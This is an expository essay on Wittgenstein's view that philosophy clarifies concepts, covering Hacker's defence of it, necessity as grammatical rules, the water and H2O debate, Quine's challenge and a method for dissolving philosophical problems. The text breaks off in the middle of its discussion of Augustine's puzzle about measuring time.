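# Philosophy as the clarification of concepts: Wittgenstein's view, Hacker's defence, and what follows for AI

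## What does it mean to say that philosophy clarifies concepts and builds no theories?

The idea that philosophy is the clarification of concepts goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951), an Austrian philosopher who taught at Cambridge. Wittgenstein held that philosophy is not a science and that philosophers have no theories to offer about the world. He thought philosophical problems come from misunderstanding concepts that people already use. His remedy was to describe how we use the words in a puzzling question, until we can answer it or no longer feel that it needs an answer. The view was very influential in Britain in the 1950s and 1960s and became less so from the 1970s. Its most persistent defender is the Oxford philosopher P. M. S. Hacker (born 1939).

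### Empirical and conceptual questions

The view depends on a distinction between questions that can look alike. For example, "Where in the brain is activity highest when someone recalls a face?" and "Is a memory a thing stored in the brain?" are both about memory and the brain, and both sound like questions for a neuroscientist.

The question about recall is empirical, so observation or experiment could settle it. In *Distributed Cortical Regions for the Recall of People, Places, and Objects*, Kidder, Silson and colleagues (2025) used brain scans to study a closely related question. Their earlier work had found one region for recalling people and another for recalling places in the medial parietal cortex, on the inner surface of the brain towards the back. They predicted that this area would also contain a region for recalling objects. The new scans showed the regions for people and places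 again, but not the predicted region for objects.

Scientists often treat the question about storage as another empirical question. *Memory* (2019) replaces the popular idea that a memory is a fixed thing in the brain with the idea that it is a changing chemical process between neurons. Other researchers look for the "engram", the physical trace that learning leaves in the nervous system. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* (2026) sets out competing accounts of where and how the brain stores what someone has learned.

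A Wittgensteinian would ask what observation would show that the answer is yes. Suppose experimenters find every connection between neurons that changes when a woman learns a telephone number, and she forgets the number when they reverse the changes. Both sides could accept this result and still disagree over whether the changed connections are her memory of the number, and whether her brain "stores" it in the way a notebook does. To make progress, they would have to look at how we use "remember", "memory" and "store". A notebook stores a number for someone who can read the notebook, and nobody reads their own neurons. The legal scholars Michael Pardo and Dennis Patterson similarly argue that if the brain held a recording of what we know, we would have to remember how to get at the recording and how to interpret it, so the recording could not explain remembering.

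*Is Neurolaw Conceptually Confused?* reports this argument but holds that fifty years of cognitive science have made the Wittgensteinian framework obsolete. The complaint has some merit. We speak of memory on a hard drive without supposing that anyone inside the computer reads it, so Pardo and Patterson's point has less force against a scientist who has given "store" a technical sense. In *Some Remarks on Philosophy and on Wittgenstein's Conception of Philosophy*, Hacker (2015) accepts that scientists may use a familiar word in a new sense, provided that they explain it and do not draw conclusions that depend on the old one. But he thinks they usually want to tell us about memory in the ordinary sense, in which case it is nonsense to say that memories are stored in synaptic connections. The two sides agree about the neurons, so another brain scan is unlikely to settle the dispute. Even so,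 their disagreement need not be about words. Physicists can also accept the same data and disagree about what it means, and opponents of Hacker's view think that philosophical disputes are often of that kind.

*What is philosophy, round 372* (Leiter Reports, 2013) reproduces Hacker's longer list of questions that he thinks no experiment can settle, including whether the mind is the brain, what the meaning of a word is, whether we have free will, and whether a tree that falls on a desert island makes any noise. He calls these conceptual questions, which are about what it makes sense to say. In his view, a philosopher can never excuse a failure to answer one by saying that the experimental results are not in yet.

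Not relying on experiments does not distinguish philosophy from mathematics. Hacker says the difference is that mathematicians form new concepts by proving theorems, while philosophers describe concepts we already have. Philosophical questions are not practical ones either. In his lecture *Wittgenstein and his impact upon Anglophone philosophy*, Hacker gives the example of Augustine, who could not understand how it is possible to measure time. Showing him how a clock works would not have helped.

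### From the *Tractatus* to the *Investigations*

Wittgenstein came to this position in two stages. In the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, published in German in 1921 and in English translation in 1922, he argued that a proposition is a picture of a possible state of affairs and is true if that state of affairs exists. The true propositions together make up the whole of natural science (remark 4.11), so philosophy has no truths of its own to add. Wittgenstein concluded that philosophy is not one of the natural sciences (4.111). It is "not a theory but an activity", and its object is the logical clarification of thoughts (4.112). Near the end of the book he described how a philosopher would carry out this activity strictly (6.53). The philosopher would state only propositions of natural science and, whenever someone else tried to say something metaphysical, would show him that he had given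 no meaning to some of the signs in his sentence. Wittgenstein admitted that the other person would not feel that he was learning philosophy.

Clarification at this stage meant logical analysis. "It is raining and it is cold" is true only if both of its parts are true, and Wittgenstein thought that the truth of every proposition depends in a similar way on the truth of elementary propositions, which consist only of names in combination. He thought that everyday language conceals this structure and that analysis would reveal it. A well-known difficulty is that the book's own sentences about language and the world are not pictures of possible facts. At 6.54 Wittgenstein accepted that they are therefore senseless and compared them to a ladder that the reader must throw away after climbing it.

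Wittgenstein believed that he had solved the problems of philosophy, and for most of the 1920s he did other work, including school teaching and architecture. After he returned to Cambridge in 1929 he changed his mind about a great deal, and by 1931 he was calling his first book dogmatic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwig Wittgenstein* (2002) explains that he had left a gap between question and answer. He had said that analysis must end in elementary propositions but had left it for later to find out what form they have. An empirical scientist can reasonably do that, but Wittgenstein now thought that a philosopher cannot, because nothing that matters to a philosophical problem remains to be discovered.

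His second major book, the *Philosophical Investigations*, came out in 1953, two years after his death. Sections 89 to 133 contain most of what he had to say about philosophy itself. Hacker divides them in the middle of section 108. Wittgenstein wrote the part before that point in 1937 to diagnose what had gone wrong in his first book, and he took most of the part after it from manuscripts of the early 1930s. In the first book he had claimed to find a pure logical order beneath the untidy surface of language, but he came to think that he had required this order from the start. Its purity was "not a result of investigation" (107).

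Wittgenstein found that what we call "language" and "sentence" is a family of structures more or less related to one another (108). He usually compares language to games. Chess, football and patience have no single feature in common that makes them games, only similarities that overlap from case to case. If language is like this, it has no final analysis, and its essence is not "something that lies beneath the surface" (92). We already have everything in view and need to arrange it better. A person with a philosophical problem does not know his way about (123) because he has no clear view of how he uses his words (122). An ordered overview of related expressions helps him. Wittgenstein calls this a surveyable or "perspicuous" representation. The philosopher gathers reminders of how we speak, chosen for the problem at hand (127), and can do so by more than one method (133).

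Scholars disagree about how deep the break between the books goes. Hacker, in his lecture, calls the later vision "diametrically opposed" to the earlier one. On his reading, the young Wittgenstein was still pursuing the oldest aim of metaphysics, insight into the necessary order of the world, and added only that language can show this order but not describe it. Heal (2011), in *Wittgenstein, Ludwig Josef Johann (1889–1951)*, finds that Wittgenstein continued to think that philosophical puzzles often come from misleading pictures of how language works, and that quasi-scientific theories do not help with them. Hutto, in *'Description Alone' and the Future of Philosophy*, also finds a continuity in the structure of the two views. In the later work, "forms of life", the shared human activities in which words have their use, take over the role of logical form. They set the limits of what makes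 sense and cannot themselves be explained, but unlike logical form they change over time.

On the narrower question of whether philosophers should build theories, Wittgenstein's view probably changed little, since he rules out much the same thing in remark 4.112 of the Tractatus and section 109 of the Philosophical Investigations. But he broke his own rule in the Tractatus by giving a general account of what every possible proposition must be like, which is hard to describe as anything but a theory.

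### Grammar and theory

The later Wittgenstein held that philosophers describe "grammar", by which he meant all the rules that fix what makes sense in a language, not only the rules for putting sentences together that are taught in school. Hacker defines it as everything that has to be settled for an expression to have sense. "Two miles north of the North Pole" follows the school rules but breaks a rule for the use of "north of". "I don't know what he wants" expresses ignorance, while "I don't know what I want" normally expresses indecision. Linguists mostly ignore such rules, but philosophers care about them where people are tempted to break them, often because two expressions look alike but are used differently.

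"I have a pain" resembles "I have a penny", so a pain can seem like a possession that, unlike a penny, its owner cannot give to anyone else. Hacker thinks this resemblance misled even P. F. Strawson, a leading Oxford philosopher of the last century, who described having a pain as a kind of ownership that logically cannot be transferred.

Speakers follow this grammar correctly, as players follow the rules of a game, but they often cannot say what it is. Hacker's favourite illustration comes from his friend Bede Rundle. We say "There isn't nearly enough sugar in the coffee" and never "There isn't almost enough sugar in the coffee", because "nearly" and "almost" behave differently with a negation. Hacker estimates that he has asked about two thousand people, in audiences over thirty years, to explain the difference, and nobody has given him the answer. The test is informal, but it makes it plausible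 that someone can use a word perfectly well and still need help to describe its use.

"Theory" also has a restricted meaning in this debate. When Wittgenstein writes in section 109 that "we may not advance any kind of theory", he adds that nothing in the work may be hypothetical and that description must replace explanation. A theory in this sense is a set of hypotheses that explains facts and could turn out to be false. It may be a prediction about what we will observe, a proposal about a hidden mechanism, or an inference that something exists because it would best explain the evidence. Engram researchers build theories of all these kinds. Someone who points out that we say people forget telephone numbers, but never say that synapses do, has not proposed a rival mechanism.

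Hacker also denies that a description becomes a theory by being systematic. He compares the philosopher's work to describing a country's laws. The comparison is good, but it raises a worry because lawyers disagree about what the law is and sometimes get it wrong. A description of rules may likewise be mistaken even if it involves no hypothesis about nature. Hacker grants that some uses of words are hard to survey and that prejudice gets in the way. He also leaves more room for argument than Wittgenstein's wording suggests. Wittgenstein wrote that philosophy "neither explains nor deduces anything" (126), but Hacker is willing to arrange familiar rules step by step until an incoherence becomes clear.

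### Six claims about philosophy

Hacker attributes six claims to the work that Wittgenstein did after 1933.

1. Philosophy has no subject matter of its own. Wittgenstein denies that any region of reality belongs to philosophers in the way that living things belong to biologists.
2. There are no philosophical propositions. He denies that philosophers end up with statements of fact like those of chemists or historians.
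3. There are no theses in philosophy. He denies that anyone can state how things must be independently of our language, as he himself had tried to do when he wrote that the world consists of facts and not of things.
4. There are no theories in philosophy. He denies that philosophers explain anything by hypotheses that evidence might overturn.
5. There is no philosophical knowledge comparable to the knowledge that scientists achieve. He denies that philosophers add to what we know about the world.
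6. Philosophy is an activity of conceptual clarification whose purpose is to resolve philosophical problems. He denies that philosophers should be aiming at a body of doctrine that would be worth having apart from the problems it removes.

Most of these denials come with a qualification, such as "in the sense in which the sciences have them". When the chair of the London lecture objected that philosophy has some content, Hacker agreed. He replied that one could say its subject matter is the elucidation of concepts, and that he had meant only that it has no subject matter of the kind that yields empirical knowledge. He counts economics and history among the sciences for this purpose, so the qualified denials rule out more than an imitation of physics and are less trivial than they may seem. The ban on theses has no such qualification. It rests on the argument that sentences which seem to state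 necessary facts about the world are really rules for the use of words. Without that argument, a philosopher could accept that philosophy has no experiments and still look for necessary truths about reality.

Hacker does not accept all of Wittgenstein's conception of philosophy. He thinks we do learn from philosophy, though what we learn is about our own concepts. He also thinks Wittgenstein had theoretical philosophy in mind and paid little attention to ethics, politics and law. In those fields, Hacker says, philosophers may properly debate how we should live and what laws we should have, as well as clarify the terms of the debate.

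### Hacker, Ryle and Strawson

Hacker became a fellow of St John's College, Oxford, in 1966. With his colleague Gordon Baker he wrote the first two volumes of a long commentary on the *Investigations*, published in 1980 and 1985, and from 1976 they ran a graduate seminar on Wittgenstein for more than a decade. Hacker finished the commentary alone. He then applied the method to science in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), written with the neuroscientist Max Bennett, and to human nature in a series of four volumes. These large books work through concepts such as knowledge, emotion and morality one after another, whereas Wittgenstein wrote short and often unfinished remarks. Hacker would say that both serve the same purpose, because an overview of a group of concepts removes present confusions and guides later thinking about them.

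The metaphor of a map links him to Gilbert Ryle (1900–1976), who made the phrase "logical geography" famous, although Wittgenstein had used the same comparison with his pupils in the early 1930s. Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) attacks Descartes's doctrine that mind and body are two separate things. According to *On Picturing a Candle*, Bennett and Hacker attack the same dualism, but they find it in neuroscientists who say that the brain sees or thinks. Ryle wanted to refute one official doctrine about the mind and redraw the map of mental concepts. Wittgenstein was more interested in the temptations that lead people into such doctrines, including those he had felt himself, and he wanted a method that would let him stop doing philosophy once the confusion was resolved.

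Strawson (1919–2006) was further from Wittgenstein. In *Individuals* (1959) he proposed a "descriptive metaphysics", which describes the most general features of how we think about the world, and contrasted it with "revisionary" metaphysics, which recommends a better way of thinking. Strawson wanted a general account of our conceptual scheme for its own sake, whereas Wittgenstein wanted "an order with a particular end in view", one of many possible orders (132). At the London lecture, an audience member asked Hacker whether his own descriptions of concepts were something like Strawson's. Hacker said no. He said that Strawson had drawn the distinction in a short introduction, written in haste at his editor's request, and later took it back because he had decided that revisionary metaphysicians offer no alternative scheme and are only confused about the one we have. Hacker elsewhere lists Strawson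 among the Oxford philosophers who followed Wittgenstein to some degree while criticising him extensively.

The leading opponent of this view today is Timothy Williamson, also of Oxford, who holds that philosophy differs from the sciences no more than they differ from one another. If Hacker is right, finding out how the world works may take a different ability from clarifying the concepts we use to describe it. A brilliant physicist could then be a poor philosopher, and so could a machine that makes discoveries in physics.

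## Why would philosophical truths be rules for words and not facts about the world?

Wittgenstein's ban on philosophical theses depends on a view about necessity. Some statements seem incapable of being false, such as "Whatever someone knows is true" or "Nothing can be red all over and green all over at the same time". Many metaphysicians think that these statements describe necessity in the world, or *de re* necessity. In their view, some things could not have been otherwise because of their own nature, whatever language we speak. Wittgenstein thought that the statements are rules for the use of words that only look like descriptions, and he called them grammatical propositions. Hacker also calls them "norms of representation", because they govern how we may represent things.

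Marconi (2011), in *Wittgenstein and Williamson on Conceptual Analysis*, argues that Wittgenstein's whole conception of philosophy comes from this view. If Wittgenstein is right about necessity, Marconi says, it is hard to see how philosophy could be anything other than an investigation of concepts. He adds that Williamson assumes the view is wrong without ever arguing against it.

### The argument from necessity

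Marconi pieces the argument together from remarks in the *Tractatus* and finds that Wittgenstein kept its main idea in his later work. In outline, it goes like this:

1. A sentence that describes the world could have been false. If a biologist says that macaques have a certain kind of neuron in a certain part of the brain, the neurons might have been somewhere else.
2. A necessary statement could not have been false, so its negation would have to describe something impossible.
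3. Nobody can meaningfully describe something impossible, so the negation has no sense.
4. If a sentence describes something, its negation makes sense too. So the necessary statement does not describe anything.
5. People nevertheless have a use for the statement, and they use it as a rule.

In section 251 of the *Investigations* Wittgenstein applies the idea to "Every rod has a length". I can imagine two tables having the same length, or one being longer. But when I try to imagine that every rod has a length, I just imagine a rod, and I don't know what a picture of the opposite would show. The sentence states what we call "the length of a rod". In the next section he notices that we are inclined to reply "Of course!" to "This body has extension", though we could equally reply "Nonsense!"

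"Red is darker than pink" resembles "Iron is denser than aluminium", but people learned that iron is denser by weighing samples, whereas nobody had to compare red things with pink things to learn that red is darker. If someone claimed to have a red sample lighter than a pink one, we would say that he had used one of the words wrongly. Hacker concludes that "Red is darker than pink" is a licence to draw an inference. If A is red and B is pink, we may infer without looking again that A is darker than B. For example, if a friend tells us on the telephone that her curtains are red and her chairs are pink, we can say that the curtains are darker without having seen either.

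We also say that the curtains *must* be darker, as if something in the colours compelled them to be. In *A Normative Conception of Necessity*, Hacker traces the "must" to our own attitude. We hold on to this way of describing colours whatever happens, and conclude that anyone whose description conflicts with it is mistaken.

"Whatever someone knows is true" works in a similar way. Suppose a man says he knows that the last train leaves at eleven, but he arrives to find that it left at half past ten. We say that he only thought he knew, not that he had false knowledge, and philosophers don't need to collect more cases before generalising. Marconi's rule is that we should apply the concept of knowledge to something only if we are prepared to apply the concept of truth to it. The apparent necessity in the nature of knowledge is therefore a rule about how speakers ought to use the concept.

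It is still a fact that English speakers follow this rule, and an observer could discover it. Marconi therefore accepts that philosophy is in one way a kind of anthropology, a comparison Wittgenstein also made. But philosophers belong to the community whose rules they describe, so the rules also bind them. Marconi compares their descriptions to "We do not eat peas with our hands", which a parent can say both to report a custom and to enforce it. How philosophers can tell which rules are in force is a separate difficulty.

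If philosophers deal in statements of this kind, experiments cannot help them, because experimenters need rules for their words before they can describe any result. A surveyor can find out by measuring that a field is a hundred metres long, but not that a metre has a hundred centimetres. Philosophy also could not be a science that works without experiments, because such a science would need necessary facts to discover, and on Wittgenstein's view there are none.

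The conclusion holds only for philosophical statements that are necessary. Whether anything exists besides physical things, for example, could be a contingent matter, and then the argument would not apply to it. Wittgenstein would say that such a question is either really empirical or a confusion about concepts, but he would have to show this for each question separately. Marconi also notes that someone can deny that there is necessity in the world without treating necessary statements as rules. The American philosopher W. V. Quine, for instance, gave up necessity almost entirely and thought that philosophy was continuous with science.

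### Nonsense, falsehood and rules

Hacker himself raises a puzzle about negation. Nobody can say what the world would have to be like for "Red is not a colour" to be true, so the sentence seems to be a kind of nonsense. But denying nonsense gives more nonsense, so "Red is a colour" would be nonsense too, yet everybody agrees that it is true.

The comparison with games suggests a solution. "The chess king moves one square at a time" states a rule, and we call it true. "The chess king moves five squares at a time" is not a rule of chess, nor does it describe a kind of king that players have yet to discover. Glock, in *Necessary Truth and Grammatical Propositions*, holds that when we call a rule true we mean only that it is in force. "Red is a colour" likewise has a use, for instance in teaching a child what sort of word "red" is, and its negation has no such use. We can therefore accept the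 sentence and reject its negation without treating either as a description.

This answer assumes that the sentence is a rule, but the first four steps of the argument establish at most that it describes nothing, which would also be true if it were empty. Wittgenstein also needs an observation about how people use the sentence. That is why Hacker tells us to look at what people do with necessary statements before asking what makes them true. We explain "bachelor" by saying that bachelors are unmarried, and we correct anyone who talks about a married bachelor. Nobody tests the sentence by interviewing bachelors. In a case like this, it is hard to think of anything the sentence does except regulate the use of a word.

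The case is harder to make for logic and mathematics. Wittgenstein did not regard contradictions as nonsense, and Hacker accepts that the truths of logic are not themselves rules, although each corresponds to a rule of inference. Mathematical conjectures are a bigger problem. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 8 is the sum of 3 and 5. If it is true, it is necessarily true, so its negation ought to be nonsense. Yet people have searched for an even number that is not such a sum, and they seem to have known exactly what they were looking for. Wittgenstein replied that a conjecture has no settled sense until a proof gives it one. This implies that mathematicians working on a conjecture do not yet fully understand the sentence they are trying to prove, which few of them are likely to accept.

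The weakest step is therefore the third. Someone who believes in necessity in the world can say that we understand a description of an impossible thing because we understand the words and how they fit together, and that we may find out only later that nothing could match the description. *Wittgenstein and necessary facts* (Marconi, 2010) examines several attempts to defeat the argument and concludes that none entirely succeeds. But most analytic philosophers now believe that science has provided counterexamples.

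### Water and H2O

The counterexamples come from two American philosophers: Saul Kripke, in his 1970 lectures, published as *Naming and Necessity*, and Hilary Putnam, in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). Until then philosophers had assumed that we can know any necessary truth *a priori*, without relying on observation. *Being Sceptical about Kripkean A Posteriori Necessities and Natural Kinds* (2020) quotes Putnam's remark that even those who disagreed about much else had taken this for granted. It credits Kripke and Putnam with persuading most analytic philosophers that some necessary truths are discoveries. The usual examples are "Water is H2O" and "Heat is mean kinetic energy".

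Putnam asks us to imagine a planet, Twin Earth, whose rivers and lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. He thinks this liquid is not water, and would not have been water in 1750 either, when no chemist could have told the two apart, because people on Earth used "water" for the substance in their own rivers, whatever its nature turned out to be. That substance is H2O. If nothing with another composition would count as water in any situation we can imagine, then water could not have been anything but H2O.

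This conclusion is about the world, and chemists had to do experiments to reach part of it. Its negation also seems to make sense. Until the 1780s most chemists thought that water was an element, and they were wrong but not talking nonsense. So the conclusion appears to be a necessary truth whose negation we understand, which the argument from necessity rules out. If science can discover what things must be like, the line between philosophy and science also looks less sharp.

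A Wittgensteinian replies that chemists made a discovery and then adopted a new rule. Before the discovery, people recognised water by its look, taste and behaviour. Chemists found that samples of water consisted of hydrogen and oxygen in fixed proportions, though they might have found something else. Afterwards they began to use this composition as a test for whether something was water, and the phrase "water that is not H2O" no longer had a use. On this account, "water is H2O" first reported a result and later expressed a rule, and it was never both a report and necessary at the same time.

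Couldrick (2022), in *Wittgenstein on necessity*, makes this plausible with a story about gold. Two communities use the word "gold" for a shiny yellow material. One builds temples with it, and the other makes sculptures and buries them with the dead as gifts for God. Both later discover that the material has two atomic structures. We would probably say that they had been confusing two substances, but they could also say that gold varies, as human beings do. If one variety is shinier, the sculptors might decide that only that variety is gold, and might pray for forgiveness for having buried their relatives with the wrong gift. The temple builders might care only about which variety is stronger. The discovery gives each community a reason to change its concept, but it does not settle which change to make.

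Wittgensteinians accept everything that chemists found about water, and deny only that chemists also found that it must be so. They can therefore answer no when Jerry Fodor, discussing another puzzle about water in the London Review of Books' *Water's water everywhere*, asks whether philosophy now proposes to "undiscover" what chemistry found.

A better objection is that the rule was not new. Putnam claims that people in 1750 already meant to use "water" for anything of the same underlying kind as their samples. Chemists would then have been applying an old rule, and they thought they were finding out what water had been all along. The Wittgensteinian can accept this. The necessity would come from the old rule that anything with a different underlying nature is not water, and experiment would show what water is made of. Neither the rule nor the experimental result is a necessary fact about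 the world. To show that there is such a fact, Kripke and Putnam would need to add that nature itself determines what counts as the same kind.

There is some evidence against that addition. Couldrick cites Keith Donnellan, who described two nearly identical, scientifically minded communities. One uses "gold" for the element with atomic number 79, and the other uses it only for that element's most common isotope. Donnellan thought this could happen even if Kripke and Putnam are right about how such words get their reference. Joseph LaPorte makes a similar point about "jade", which names two different minerals. Logic does not supply what is missing either. *On the Modal Content of A Posteriori Necessities* (2009) accepts that there may be necessities in the nature of things, but holds that a logical necessity does not guarantee one unless we have reason to think our logic corresponds with reality.

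Each side still has something to explain. Someone who thinks that water is necessarily H2O has to explain what the necessity adds to the fact and how anyone could discover it. Laboratory tests can show what a sample contains, but not that it could not have contained anything else. Saying that water is H2O "in all possible worlds" doesn't help because, as Hacker points out, this is only a more picturesque way of saying that it is necessarily H2O. He adds that philosophers used to think of necessary truths as transparent to reason, whereas newer ones like this are as opaque as the basic constants of physics.

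The Wittgensteinian has to explain why it seems natural to say that chemists in the 1780s discovered something about the same stuff Aristotle drank. If they gave "water" a new meaning, they seem to have started talking about something else. Couldrick allows that a concept can change somewhat and remain the same concept, which makes the problem less serious. But this also blurs the difference between changing a rule and changing a belief, which the Wittgensteinian needs to account for the water example.

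### Quine's doubt

Quine thought there was no such difference. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) he attacked the distinction between analytic statements, such as "All bachelors are unmarried", which are true by virtue of meaning alone, and synthetic statements, whose truth also depends on how things are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* explains that philosophers had found terms such as "knowledge" and "cause" much harder to analyse than they expected, and that this made some of them doubt the distinction.

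Quine argued that whenever philosophers try to define "analytic", they rely on notions such as sameness of meaning, which need explaining just as much. He also argued that we test our beliefs against the evidence as a group. When an experiment contradicts them, we can choose which belief to give up, and in principle we could give up any of them, including a law of logic. If so, the statements we call necessary are only the ones we would be most reluctant to give up. It might then be an empty question whether the chemists of the 1780s adopted a rule or accepted a new fact.

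Some of Quine's evidence was weak. He said he did not know whether "Everything green is extended" was analytic, and he blamed the unclarity of the word "analytic". *P. M. S. Hacker on Rudolf Carnap and H. P. Grice* (2020) describes the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's reply that the problem was the word "green", since ordinary usage does not settle whether a point with no size can be green.

H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson gave the best-known reply in "In Defence of a Dogma" (1956). They compared two claims about a neighbour's three-year-old child. If someone tells us that the child understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult part of logic, we do not believe him, but we know what would prove him right. If he tells us that the child is an adult, and insists that he does not mean unusually mature, we do not know what he is saying. People largely agree when they sort new examples in this way,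 so they must be going by some distinction, even if nobody can define it without using related terms. Grice and Strawson also thought we could distinguish someone who gives up a belief because he now thinks it false from someone who gives up a sentence because he now uses its words differently.

This reply works well for bachelors and children but less well for water, where informed people disagree about what happened. It is also unclear how much the Wittgensteinian needs the notion Quine attacked. According to Glock, philosophers such as A. J. Ayer thought the meaning of "bachelor" comes first and makes "All bachelors are unmarried" true. Wittgenstein, like Quine, rejected this idea. A convention can only establish a rule; it cannot make a statement true in the way that a cat on a mat makes it true that the cat is on the mat. In Wittgenstein's view, we use the sentence as a standard for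 applying "bachelor", and this use is part of what gives the word its meaning.

In *Passing by the Naturalistic Turn*, Hacker argues that the attack on analyticity could show that philosophy is continuous with science only if the attack succeeded, philosophy consisted of statements, and those statements were set apart by being analytic. He doubts the first condition and denies the other two. He thinks it is enough that we can tell specifying a measure from measuring, or stating a rule from applying it.

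We can usually tell whether a sentence is being used as a rule or as a statement of fact on a given occasion, but this is harder over a longer period, because people change which sentences they use as standards. Glock mentions that Euclid's axiom about parallel lines and the claim that there are no negative numbers were once models of necessary truth, and mathematicians later dropped both. He thinks that mathematicians who accepted negative numbers adopted a more powerful system of calculation, one that suited debts and the physics of slowing down, rather than discovering a fact that Euclid had missed. A follower of Quine could tell almost the same story and call it the revision of a deeply entrenched belief. *Pushing Wittgenstein and Quine Closer Together* (Kemp 2014) argues, against Hacker, that their philosophies can be reconciled.

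Quine's doubt only partly weakens the Wittgensteinian view. A Wittgensteinian can admit that no sentence is a rule forever, and that it is sometimes impossible to tell whether people are using a sentence as a rule or as a report. He only has to insist that while people use a sentence as a rule, they do not count anything as evidence against it. But he can no longer settle a dispute with a scientist merely by announcing that a sentence is a rule; he has to show that the scientist uses it as one.

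### Does grammar answer to nature?

If people adopt new rules because they work better, as they did with negative numbers, the world seems to influence what the rules are. Wittgenstein often wrote as if it did not, and he described grammar as arbitrary. But in *Zettel*, a posthumous collection of his remarks, he asked whether there is something arbitrary about our system of colours and answered "Yes and no" (358). In the second part of the *Investigations* he addressed people who believe that certain concepts are absolutely the correct ones. He said they will be able to understand how people could form different concepts if they imagine that some very general facts of nature are different.

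We weigh cheese to find out what it costs. Wittgenstein noted that this would become pointless if lumps of cheese often grew or shrank for no obvious reason (142). The rule that a kilogram is a thousand grams would not become false in such a world, but we would have little use for it. Whether a rule is useful also depends on our own nature. A community in which everyone was born blind would have no use for "Red is darker than pink".

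Couldrick compares grammar with a style of painting. A painter's skill, purposes and subject may all give her reasons to choose one style over another, and some styles are better than others for making an accurate record. We can compare the finished picture with its subject and say that she got the nose wrong, but we cannot compare the style with the subject in that way, because the style does not represent anything. Similarly, a rule for the use of words can be useful or useless, but it cannot be accurate.

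Wittgenstein used a story about people who sell wood to test how far concepts might differ. They charge by the area of ground a pile covers, whatever its height. If we spread a small pile over more ground, they agree that there is now "a lot of wood" and that it costs more. Wittgenstein concluded that they do not mean what we mean by "a lot of wood" and have a different system of payment. Couldrick, following Severin Schroeder, suggests that the buyers might admire the seller's skill in laying out the logs, as some of us pay more for attractive packaging. The story is only a sketch, and such people perhaps could not build a house without our notion of quantity. They might then need both concepts, but charging by area would still not rest on a mistake about wood.

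Critics object that if the rules could have been different, necessary truths could have been false. Quassim Cassam thinks any account of necessity must allow us to say that two and two would still make four even if everyone believed they made five. Javier Kalhat argues that a rule might not have been in force, whereas a necessary truth could not have failed to be true. Glock thinks Kalhat simply assumes the traditional view of necessity. Couldrick thinks the objection is fair but mistaken, and answers it with Adrian Moore's distinction between denying a proposition and rejecting it. Denying that bachelors are unmarried would mean using our concept of a bachelor to say something false, which nobody can do, because whoever uses the concept accepts the rule. Rejecting the proposition means no longer using the concept.

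If English speakers began to call married men bachelors, the word would have a new meaning, but no bachelor in our sense would be married. Similarly, if a whole community said that two and two make five and nobody corrected them, they would probably be doing something other than our arithmetic. The rules of our arithmetic would not have changed, and by those rules the answer would still be four. Cassam can therefore have the sentence he wants, but he may feel that it doesn't give him what he meant by it, because he wanted a guarantee that lies outside every human practice and Wittgenstein's account offers none.

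Marconi argues that necessity would not be a feature of the world even if the world forced our grammar on us, so that no creature could get by with different concepts. A set of rules would have to meet certain conditions for people to represent the world adequately with it, but the facts that impose those conditions could have been different. Our practice of weighing, for example, depends on the fact that cheese does not usually shrink without warning, but cheese might have behaved differently.

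Someone who believes in necessity in the world will object that this doesn't explain why some concepts succeed so well. Chemists who sort substances by atomic structure can predict how they will behave, while chemists who sorted them by colour could not, perhaps because the successful concepts match divisions that really exist. Couldrick, drawing on the philosopher Amie Thomasson, agrees that the success needs an explanation but thinks that ordinary facts provide it. Atomic structure largely determines how substances react, so people who want to predict reactions have good reason to classify substances by it. Gold has 79 protons in each of its atoms, and it is not clear what more we could explain by adding that it must have them.

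## How is a philosophical problem dissolved, step by step?

If necessary statements are rules for the use of words, someone with a philosophical problem needs to find out which rules bear on his question and where he has lost track of them, rather than learn more facts about the world. Wittgenstein never wrote out a procedure for this, but many of his worked examples follow much the same course, which we can set out in five steps.

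1. Find the question that puzzles. It often begins "What is ...?" or "How can one ...?" and concerns something that everyone does without difficulty.
2. Find the picture or analogy that makes it puzzling.
3. Collect reminders of how people use the words in the question (127).
4. Order the reminders into a surveyable representation, so that the puzzled person sees how the uses are related (122).
5. Ask the question again in the same words and see whether it still needs an answer.

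Finding the picture is usually the hardest part. Wittgenstein dictated the *Blue Book* to his Cambridge pupils in 1933 and 1934. In it he says that a philosophically puzzled man sees a law in the way we use a word, tries to apply it consistently, and arrives at a paradox. One of his examples is "How can one think what is not the case?" If I believe that King's College is on fire when it isn't, there is no fire for me to think about, so what am I thinking? The question seems as hard as "How can we hang a thief who doesn't exist?" Wittgenstein answers that I can't hang a thief who doesn't exist, but I can look for him. We had compared thinking of something with doing something to it. Looking for something is a better comparison, and nobody finds it mysterious that people look for things that aren't there.

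The reminders are usually descriptions of situations, because the same words can be used differently in different circumstances. Wittgenstein used the term "language-game" for language together with the activities it belongs to. Hardman (2025), in *Wittgenstein's method is simple*, thinks the whole method comes down to one instruction from section 486, to describe language-games. His example is the Wittgensteinian philosopher Frank Ebersole, who asked what an action involves in addition to a bodily movement. Moving a pawn seems to be more than moving a hand, so philosophers look for the extra ingredient. Ebersole instead described eleven situations. In one, a girl from the country applies for a job as a dancer, watches a belly dancer demonstrate, and says she could not make those bodily movements. She means that it would be indecent. The movements she has in mind are already actions, with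 nothing added. Ebersole concluded that "bodily movement" and "action" describe the same thing from a physiological and a social point of view, and he stopped looking for the ingredient.

Wittgenstein's model of a surveyable representation was the colour octahedron, a solid figure with white at the top, black at the bottom, and red, yellow, green and blue at the corners round the middle. An edge joins red to yellow, and we speak of a reddish yellow. Red and green are at opposite corners, and we have no use for "reddish green". We can see at a glance in the figure a set of rules that we have always followed but would have found hard to list. In *Wittgenstein*, Hacker (2019) calls what a philosopher achieves in this way "a clear vision of what is known and familiar".

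### Augustine on measuring time

Augustine, a bishop in Roman North Africa, set out his puzzle about measuring time in the *Confessions* (about 400). We cannot measure the past, because it has gone, or the future, because it has not come yet, or the present, because it has no length. So there seems to be nothing to measure, although people measure time every day.

Wittgenstein suggests that Augustine thought of measuring time as like measuring a length, such as the distance between two marks on a band that moves past us while we can see only a tiny bit of it at once. One mark has gone by before the other arrives. If measuring means laying a ruler against something, the whole of it has to be present, and an hour is never present as a whole. Augustine kept this picture of measuring and concluded that what he measures must be something present, namely the impression that passing things leave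 in his mind.

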